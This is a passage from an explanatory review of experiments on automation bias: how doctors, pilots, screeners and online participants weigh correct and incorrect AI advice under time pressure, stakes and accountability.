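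Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen about 37% more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. But they did not look more at the explanations on the screen, or significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor. Festor and colleagues saw no sign that the doctors were trying to work out why the advice was wrong. They may not have needed to in order to recognise the danger, because they had already chosen a dose and could see that the recommended one was far from it.

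Doctors asked for a colleague's opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after an unsafe recommendation. Those with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for help more often than their seniors (70% versus 28%). The junior doctors also stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations on their own authority, but the difference was not significant. In one of each doctor's two dangerous cases, the researcher playing the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors accepted an unsafe dose that they had first decided to stop.

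A third of the recommendations in this experiment were unsafe, far more than any hospital would tolerate. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. That may be acceptable, since the patient would get the dose the doctor had chosen, but it would remove much of the benefit of an aid that recommended better doses than doctors do.

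A larger experiment on sepsis used advice that was often poor but not deliberately dangerous. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. An aid can therefore recommend better treatment than doctors give on average, but worse treatment for the patients about whom they most want advice.

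The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with one of three types of advice. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the recommendations would have led them to the best treatment in only 31.8%, so these physicians did not defer to the aid. But doing better than such a poor aid does not show that they decided better than they would have with no advice.

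Comparing types of advice reveals more about whether the recommendations helped. Physicians who received a less prescriptive type chose the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions, significantly less often than those who saw plain recommendations. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a concrete recommendation, even a weak one, probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment, and that they then adapted and improved it. In a related study of sepsis decisions, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), seeing what other clinicians had done also led many participants to second-guess their first choice.

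This seems to conflict with the icing experiment, in which the more prescriptive display was more dangerous. The kind of decision may explain the difference. A treatment plan can be partly right, and a physician can start from a doubtful recommendation and change it. A pilot in a stall has to choose between opposite actions and has little time to revise the choice.

### Doctors who followed bad advice

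Two other experiments give less reassuring results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot released in 2024, as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians could see the chatbot's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

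Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The course had evidently not fully protected them from wrong advice. A trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), has since tested a way to reduce the problem.

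No group in Qazi and colleagues' trial worked without the chatbot, so the result combines the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice. On the three altered cases, one group received right advice and the other wrong advice, so the difference between them is the gain plus the loss. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, a difference of 14 points over all six implies a difference of about 28 points on the altered ones. The aid would have to be right 75% of the time to break even if the gain were 7 points and the loss 21, but only 25% of the time if the gain were 21 and the loss 7. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but part of it may come from the right advice that only one group received on the altered cases.

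*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 family doctors in Madrid held with simulated patients, all of them difficult to diagnose. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened in and showed the doctor possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors worked without its help. It still produced diagnoses in the background, but they did not see them.

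Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 62.3% of unaided consultations and 74.6% of aided ones, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The first diagnosis was correct in 47.8% of unaided consultations and 57.0% of aided ones, a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. Aided consultations lasted about 35 seconds longer. Neither group of doctors had access to other reference sources, so the study does not show how the assistant compares with an ordinary search. One of the authors' listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

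The hidden diagnoses allow an estimate of how many mistakes the assistant caused. It displayed a wrong diagnosis in 51 of the aided consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%). In the unaided consultations, the hidden diagnosis was wrong in 47, and doctors made the same mistake in 19 of those (40%) without seeing it. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matching errors would have happened anyway. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible both with no harm and with an increase of up to 37 points.

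We can also roughly estimate G and L for the first diagnosis from the published counts, if we assume that a first diagnosis was correct whenever it matched a correct AI suggestion.

| First diagnosis correct | AI diagnosis hidden | AI diagnosis shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| AI wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Right advice gains about 18 points and wrong advice loses about 18, so the assistant breaks even when it is right about 50% of the time. It was right in 62% of all consultations, which fits the small improvement in first diagnoses. The figures are unadjusted and come from only a few dozen consultations in each cell, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 50%. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. A current model would probably be right more often, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot,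 so the loss from wrong advice (L) could change as well as the share of advice that is right (r).

Cusacovich and colleagues also looked at which cases and doctors benefited most. When they divided the cases into four groups by difficulty, aided doctors did 44 percentage points better than unaided ones on the hardest group, 31 points better on the next hardest, and almost the same on the third. On the easiest cases, aided doctors did 8 points worse. The doctors who were weakest without the aid gained 35 points from using it, while the strongest had no measurable gain.

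We would expect this if people who are usually right have little to gain. But the method exaggerates the pattern. The researchers defined a hard case as one that unaided doctors often got wrong, and each case had only about three unaided consultations. If those few doctors erred by chance, the case would count as hard, and the aided doctors would seem to have benefited from the assistant even if it had no effect. The ranking of doctors has the same weakness, since it depends on about nine unaided consultations each. Cusacovich and colleagues treat both results as hypotheses to test, not findings.

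### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in how easily an expert could detect errors in the advice. In the simulated ward, a doctor could reject an extreme dose without knowing the ideal one. A wrong diagnosis can be harder to reject because several diseases may explain the same symptoms, and a chatbot can give a fluent argument for the wrong one. The pilots perhaps had the least information for checking the advice, and they had the largest measured drop in performance.

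The studies also differed in when doctors saw the advice. The intensive-care doctors had committed to a dose before they saw any advice, so they could compare the two. The physicians in Pakistan could read the chatbot's answer before forming a view. In Madrid, the suggestions appeared while the doctor was still questioning the patient, and the assistant also proposed what to ask next. A wrong suggestion could therefore influence both the doctor's conclusion and the evidence they collected, which makes that evidence a poor independent check on the aid.

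Neither explanation is proven. The simulated ward study combined obvious errors with an independent first judgement, so either could explain its good result. Separating the two would require an experiment that showed the same experts both obvious and subtle errors, some before and some after they made their own decisions.

The harm done by wrong advice also depends on where the errors come from. Qazi and colleagues chose where to put mistakes, while the Madrid assistant made its own, which tended to fall on cases that the doctors also found difficult. Unaided doctors got 64% of first diagnoses right when the hidden AI diagnosis was right, but only 30% when it was wrong. Wrong advice could therefore lower their accuracy by at most 30 percentage points, because they would have been wrong on the remaining cases anyway. The possible loss is much larger when errors are planted in cases that experts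 would otherwise get right. An experiment with planted errors may be a good test of whether experts notice mistakes, but it can overestimate how much harm a real aid's mistakes would do.

### Learning from evidence that contradicts an aid

Experts who cannot tell when a particular piece of advice is wrong might still learn from experience that an aid is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with people who said they worked as doctors. In the first experiment, 105 participants (after exclusions) each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had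 recovered.

The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it under either label. Yet physicians gave the drug to 89% of patients with the "high" label and only 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but their average ratings were 70 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

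Following the labels produced misleading evidence for them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients, only because more of the "high" patients received the drug. A physician who compared only total recoveries would conclude that the labels were right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare the two groups' treated patients with each other, and do the same for their untreated patients. This was difficult because the average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated.

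In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated and could have seen that they recovered as often as treated patients, so a shortage of untreated patients does not explain these ratings well. The high recovery rate probably contributed to them, since earlier research has found that people tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway.

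In the first experiment, the effect of the labels on treatment was not significantly related to the physicians' general attitude to AI or to their rating of this system's reliability.

Vinas and colleagues point out that following the labels may have been sensible at first, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients and have good reason to follow established classifications in ordinary practice. The physicians might also have been more sceptical if the researchers had described the system as experimental. But this defence applies better to their early treatment decisions than to their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. A hospital that relied on its doctors to notice a faulty classification of this kind would have the same problem, because treating patients according to the labels could produce a difference in recovery that seemed to confirm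 them.

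## How time pressure changes the checking of advice

The doctors in the simulated ward had no time limit and stopped most of the dangerous doses. An operator with only a few seconds can collect much less evidence against a wrong recommendation. Psychologists often analyse hurried choices with the drift diffusion model, which adds time to signal detection theory. In this model, the operator receives a stream of evidence rather than a single reading, and has to decide when to stop watching it.

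### Starting point and boundaries

Suppose an airport screener has to decide whether an X-ray image shows a knife. The model treats the decision as a point moving along a line, with a boundary for "knife" at one end and a boundary for "no knife" at the other. On average, the evidence moves the point towards the right answer at a steady rate, called the drift, but random noise pushes it back and forth. The screener answers when the point reaches a boundary, and noise sometimes carries it to the wrong one.

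Clear images have a high drift, meaning that evidence for the correct answer builds up quickly. A hurried screener sets the boundaries, the amounts of evidence needed to choose each answer, closer together than a careful one does. This saves time but allows a short run of misleading evidence to decide the answer. Advice moves the starting point towards the boundary for the answer the aid recommends, so the screener needs less evidence to agree with the aid than to disagree.

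When the noise is 1, the probability of a right answer is

P = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va)),

where v is the drift, a is the distance between the boundaries, and z is the distance from the starting point to the wrong boundary. Take a drift of 1 and boundaries 2 apart. Without advice, the screener starts in the middle (z = 1) and is right 88% of the time. If wrong advice moves the start by 0.2 towards the wrong answer (z = 0.8), accuracy falls to 81%. With boundaries only 1 apart, the same shift lowers accuracy from 73% to 52%, barely better than guessing.

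| | Wrong advice | No advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (boundaries 2 apart) | 81% | 88% | 93% |
| Hurried (boundaries 1 apart) | 52% | 73% | 87% |

The shift affects the hurried screener more because it covers two fifths of the distance to the boundary, compared with one fifth for the unhurried screener. Without advice, a hurried screener is less accurate but decides in about 30% of the time an unhurried one takes.

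Time pressure therefore roughly triples both the gain from right advice (from 5 points to 14) and the loss from wrong advice (from 7 to 21). Because both grow by about the same factor, the break-even reliability stays at about 60%. The model predicts that time pressure will increase the benefit of an aid above that level and the harm from an aid below it.

With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the hurried screener would be right in 85% of cases and the unhurried one in 92%, so hurrying people would not by itself improve their decisions. Time pressure could raise aided accuracy only if it also made people lean further towards the advice. If that shift towards the advice doubled to 0.4 under time pressure, the hurried screener would be right 93% of the time, slightly more often than the unhurried one. But the larger shift would also raise the break-even reliability to 69%.

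In the master's thesis *Under Pressure*, Van Rossum (2025) fitted the model to the decisions of 74 people who judged patterns resembling QR codes. Each received advice from an AI system or a human expert, and the advice was right either 80% of the time (good) or 60% of the time (poor). As the model assumes, advice mainly moved the starting point. The shift towards agreement was generally larger under time pressure. With a human adviser, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was good. With an AI adviser, it reduced a tendency to lean against poor advice but did not increase dependence on good advice. People had shown that tendency when they had enough time, and it was a mistake, since even advice that is right 60% of the time is better than none.

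An aid could affect a decision by shifting its starting point, or the operator might respond directly to a warning and hardly use the evidence. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a computational model to distinguish between these possibilities in a simulated air traffic control task.

### When hurrying people helps

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with a diagnostic aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its advice. This greater dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

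The improvement suggests that time pressure did more than narrow the boundaries. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a related experiment by Rice and Keller that may explain the improvement. People with enough time to form their own judgement tended to follow it and ignore a highly reliable aid, and they did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people tended to comply with the aid, and they did as well as it or better.

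Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. This may be because people who can find the target themselves in two seconds gain little from a deadline that pushes them towards the aid. In the diffusion model, an easy target corresponds to a higher drift, and if the drift doubles from 1 to 2, right advice adds about 8 points to a hurried person's accuracy instead of 14.

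These results do not justify using deadlines to correct disuse. They depend on the aid being better than the person, and a deadline would make an operator who already gives a poor aid too much weight do even worse. An organisation that knew an aid was that much better could instead tell operators so, or let the aid decide.

### Searching less and still overriding the aid

Later experiments on visual search have not found the same improvement. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They viewed each image through a small window that they moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the image they inspected. Some participants had 5 seconds for each bag and others had 10. In half the trials, they first saw the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of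 the time.

Participants given 10 seconds were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those given 5 seconds. The aid lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%, and hurried participants showed no sign of depending on it more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experimenters had set much stricter deadlines, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. They also point out that giving the aid little weight made sense, because their participants did better alone.

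That defence fits the unhurried participants better than the hurried ones. The aid's sensitivity was 2.59. Across aided and unaided trials together, sensitivity was 2.81 in the unhurried group and only 1.96 in the hurried group. The hurried group therefore had good reason to depend on the aid more, but apparently did not.

Mouse records show that participants uncovered 47% of the screen when there was no weapon and 27% when there was one, because they could stop once they found it. The difference was 23 percentage points with 10 seconds per bag and 17 points with 5 seconds. It was also smaller with the aid (18 points) than without it (22 points). Time pressure and the aid thus both led people to stop searching sooner when they had found nothing.

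Stopping a search early makes a missed weapon more likely. Time pressure lowered accuracy by 9.4 points for bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points for bags without one. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon". But a real screener who passes a bag without finishing the search because the queue is growing can also miss a weapon.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used a similar method with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched simulated medical images for particular letters. Time pressure reduced their sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. They also searched less when hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly.

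Participants using the aid always had lower sensitivity than the aid alone, with or without time pressure. They could have matched the aid by copying it, so they must have overridden it in some cases and lost more than they gained. They checked too little to correct the aid reliably, and a shorter search makes such losses more likely because it gives people less evidence for judging when the aid is wrong.

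### Advice before or after a first judgement

An operator can see advice before examining a case or only after making a first judgement. Two further luggage-screening experiments each tested one of these orders. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image and worked without an aid, with a highly reliable one or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and time pressure lowered performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came afterwards, and time pressure lowered performance only among participants without an aid. Neither experiment found that time pressure improved performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done on its own.

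This favours giving advice second, but the two orders came from separate experiments, and other differences between those experiments might have contributed. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared the orders within one experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked 316 online workers to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules. The best medicine earned one point and a correct but second-best one half a point. A simulated AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so on its own it would have scored 70% of the possible points.

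The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI system's recommendation immediately, to see it after giving a first answer, or to work without it. A fourth group received a random mixture of these arrangements. All participants worked for 20 minutes. Half also saw timers on the screen, including one that allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red when the time ran out. Participants could still answer after that.

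| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Accepted wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No timers, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, advice second | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Timers, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, advice second | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice first or second. With timers, people who saw it first were quicker but accepted wrong or second-best advice much more often, though their scores were still similar to those of people who saw it second. Both orders raised scores more with timers than without, as the diffusion model predicts for a fairly good aid. Seeing the advice first added 11 points without timers and 23 points with them.

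Which order is better under time pressure therefore depends on how much harm delay causes. At these speeds, a person who sees the advice first completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points, while a person who sees it second completes about 22 puzzles and earns about 17 points. But the faster person loses about 8 points through wrong or second-best answers, compared with 5 for the slower one. Showing the advice first would suit work in which untreated cases pile up and most mistakes are minor, and showing it second would suit work in which one mistake can do more harm than several delays.

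The effect of time pressure also depends on whether it comes before or after the advice appears. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people always made a first judgement before seeing advice. Giving them less time for that judgement did not consistently make them depend on the advice more, but giving them less time to reconsider it after seeing the advice usually made them depend on the advice less.

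In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only how long participants could view the faces. They showed 129 online workers pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then removed the faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer with no time limit.

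The system's advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The improvement was significantly larger after 2 seconds than after 10, although final accuracy was similar (77.6% and 79.8%) and always below that of the system alone. Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10. Hurried participants may not have been more willing to change their answer when the advice differed from it, because most of this difference may come from their having more mistakes to correct. First answers were wrong about 37% of the time after 2 seconds and 32% after 10, so the advice differed from hurried participants' answers more often.

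Participants also had no good way to recognise the system's mistakes, because they could not look at the faces again and could only weigh its verdict against their memory. They changed their answer to match the verdict in about a third of cases where they had been guessing, whether the verdict was right or wrong, and in 6.7% of cases where they had felt certain. Time pressure did not significantly increase the harm from wrong verdicts, but each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

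Whether people do better with an aid from the start or after first working alone may depend on how much time they have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read conflicting documents and wrote an essay justifying a decision about civic life. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began on their own. With 30 minutes, those who had it from the start wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents.

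People who started an essay alone benefited greatly from an extra 20 minutes, whereas those who started with a chatbot gained little. This suggests why early advice can be harmful when there is plenty of time. The result may not carry over to quick yes-or-no decisions, because a chatbot that helps to write an essay does much more than a warning light.

### Habits that outlast the deadline

Swaroop and colleagues also found that some people overused the AI system's advice much more consistently than others. They split participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted wrong or second-best recommendations. A participant's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires predicted group membership only weakly.

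Only the group that accepted less bad advice scored higher than both the AI system alone and people working without it. This comparison is partly circular, because accepting bad advice lowers the score by definition. But the pattern was similar when the researchers grouped people by their behaviour in the first half and compared their scores in the second.

People who overuse advice may need to see it at a different point from people who don't. In the condition where advice came first on some puzzles and second on others, hurried people who overused it scored 55% on hard puzzles when it came first and 70% when it came second. For the others, the order made little difference to accuracy, and they were quicker when the advice came first. This analysis was exploratory and used only part of the sample, so it justifies testing advice systems that adapt to the person but doesn't show that they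 work.

Time pressure can also change how a person works after it ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 online workers, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off in five-minute blocks. People who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. Their behaviour under time pressure predicted who would later overuse the advice, but their behaviour before they first saw a timer did not.

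*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) reports a similar effect in 72 students at New Mexico State University, who used an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who worked under time pressure in a first session kept complying with the aid in a second, even when they had time to overrule it. Those given more time performed as well as those who were still hurried. The habit was useful because the aid remained reliable. If the aid had become less reliable between sessions, the same habit would have led students to accept more errors, and having more time might not have prevented this.

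### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Most of these experiments tested students, novices or paid online workers, and there is much less evidence from professionals. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The system was real and made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

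When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. When they used the AI system, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The system reduced the error by about 1.8 points without time pressure and 3.1 points with it. The diffusion model predicts this pattern for a useful aid, but the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance.

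Whether an estimate falls on the correct side of a test's threshold matters more to a patient than the average error. One type of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading result. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI system. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38, even though the system made the estimates more accurate on average.

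Experts made as many new mistakes with the countdown as without it (19 each), but their mistakes with the countdown were larger, with an average error of 28 percentage points compared with 19. Rosbach and colleagues had too few cases to test this difference statistically, so they only described it.

Some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice, because experts who look at the same image twice often give different estimates. The same problem affects the experiment's measure of the weight of advice, which, as mentioned earlier, rose from about 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. The researchers divided the size of the change in an estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice, instead of using the usual formula. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI system's figure is 60% and the expert's second estimate is 30%. The expert has moved 10 points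 away from the advice and is now 30 points from it, but the weight is still 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. If time pressure made estimates more erratic, the measured weight could therefore rise without experts depending more on the advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the later analysis of the same data, adds a regression that accounts for the direction of the change. The AI system's estimate again had more influence under time pressure, though still slightly less than the expert's own first estimate. More experienced experts relied less on the system. But the regression does not fully solve the problem, because the expert and the system examined the same image and would have agreed to some extent even if the system's estimate had been hidden. A comparison group that repeated the task without AI would show how much of the change came from the advice.

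In a further analysis from the same research programme, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that experts followed the AI system more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. Time pressure weakened this tendency, although it increased dependence on the system overall. These results complicate the idea that hurried experts simply fall back on what they already believe.

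Other sources of strain may add to the effect of a deadline. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that a time limit made people use AI advice less appropriately, and suggests that this was partly because it stressed them. Designers may be able to offset some of the harm. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether showing operators more about an aid's reasoning would help.

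A countdown also doesn't fully reproduce time pressure at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually have a pile of specimens to finish rather than a time limit for each one. A pathologist with forty slides left can hurry through the easy ones and spend longer on a doubtful case, whereas the experts in this experiment had ten seconds for every image they judged under time pressure.

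## How costly errors and responsibility change the use of advice

No patient's treatment depended on the pathologists' estimates. An operator whose mistake could kill someone has more reason to check advice, but may also think about who will take the blame.

Suppose an officer believes an aircraft is civilian and an aid identifies it as hostile. Let q be the probability, in the officer's view, that the aid is right. Let F be the blame for following wrong advice and O the blame for overriding right advice. An officer who only wanted to avoid blame would follow the aid whenever

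q > F / (F + O).

If both mistakes bring equal blame, the threshold is 50%. It stays at 50% if the blame for both doubles, so higher stakes alone are no reason to lean towards the aid or away from it. If overriding right advice brings twice as much blame as following wrong advice, the threshold falls to 33%, and the officer will follow some advice they believe is probably wrong. If following wrong advice brings twice as much blame, the threshold rises to 67%, and they will reject some advice they believe is probably right. The cost threshold for acting on a warning works the same way, with harm in place of blame.

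Blame could be unequal in either direction. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes "moral buffering", citing *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). An operator who defers to a machine can share responsibility with it, or with the commanders who authorised its use, and so feel less guilt if the decision turns out badly. That would lower F. But a court might think an officer who killed civilians on a computer's advice was more careless than one who made their own honest mistake, which would raise F.

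Whether the aid recommends action or inaction may also matter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer who feared blame might therefore reject advice to fire more readily than advice to hold fire.

### Bonuses and deductions

Higher stakes also make checking advice more worthwhile. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* describes how Haduong and Smith tested this with small sums of money. They asked 302 online workers in the United States to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI system's verdict and then gave a final answer. They did not know that the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI system was wrong about half of them.

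Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The first paid 50 cents for every right answer. The second paid the same but took away 80 cents for every wrong answer. The third paid 50 cents for each right answer given within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI system's verdict, some also saw the words that had influenced it, and others saw a justification written by ChatGPT.

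The deduction made people more careful, and they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. But their accuracy hardly changed, and in some ways they used the advice less well. Among participants who saw no explanation, those who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice about 6% less often than without the deduction. With ChatGPT's justifications, the drop was 8%, and people who were wrong at first also accepted right advice about 5% less often. But when the advice came with highlighted words, the deduction led people to correct more of their mistakes without giving up more right answers.

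Extra care may have failed to help partly because there was little for participants to find. In earlier research, people could tell the fake reviews from the genuine ones only 55% of the time. ChatGPT's justifications were also weak evidence, because it could write one for whichever verdict it received. An intensive-care doctor may gain more from spending an extra minute on a doubtful dose, because they can check the patient's chart. The threat to participants was also mild, since the researchers guaranteed everyone at least 20 dollars an hour.

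The time limit had a clearer effect. People took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although they could have used all 30 without losing the bonus. Under the limit, people who saw either kind of explanation corrected fewer of their own mistakes and gave up more right answers. If stress had made them rely more on the AI, as Haduong and Smith suggest, they would also have corrected more mistakes. A better explanation is that hurrying made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

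### Answering for one's decisions

In real work, the penalty for an error is often having to explain it to someone. Psychologists call this accountability, and in the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied whether it could reduce automation bias.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes how often these errors occurred without any special accountability. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenter told these students that the monitor could be wrong but their other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

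Students with the monitor overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without a monitor. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the error. They relied on the monitor this heavily even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they believed it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

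The monitor still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. It raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. It therefore had to be right more than about 80% of the time to improve accuracy overall, and it was right 88% of the time.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, lists this experiment among those in which accountability improved performance.

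The result was different for professional pilots. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said afterwards that they had felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also focused on people who saw themselves as accountable.

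Pilots may have had less to gain from the instruction than students, who normally answer to nobody in a laboratory. Pilots already have a licence to lose and years of practice explaining decisions to inspectors and colleagues. The link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors does not show that the feeling prevented errors, because careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more often.

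Responsibility does not always improve the use of advice. Haduong and Smith describe a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made people's use of AI advice less appropriate. It also matters which mistakes an organisation investigates. A hospital that reviewed only cases in which doctors had overridden an aid would raise O but not F in the formula above, and so encourage doctors to follow advice they doubted.

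### Random advice in a simulated drone war

Experiments on military decisions make the imagined stakes much higher. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online. Before the participants began, the researchers reminded them that errors could mean the suffering and death of children.

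In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images of possible targets for about two thirds of a second each. Four images carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but participants did not know that it disagreed at random half the time. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

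When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. It made little difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, or whether it looked human. Even a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box led people to reverse 65% of the answers it contradicted.

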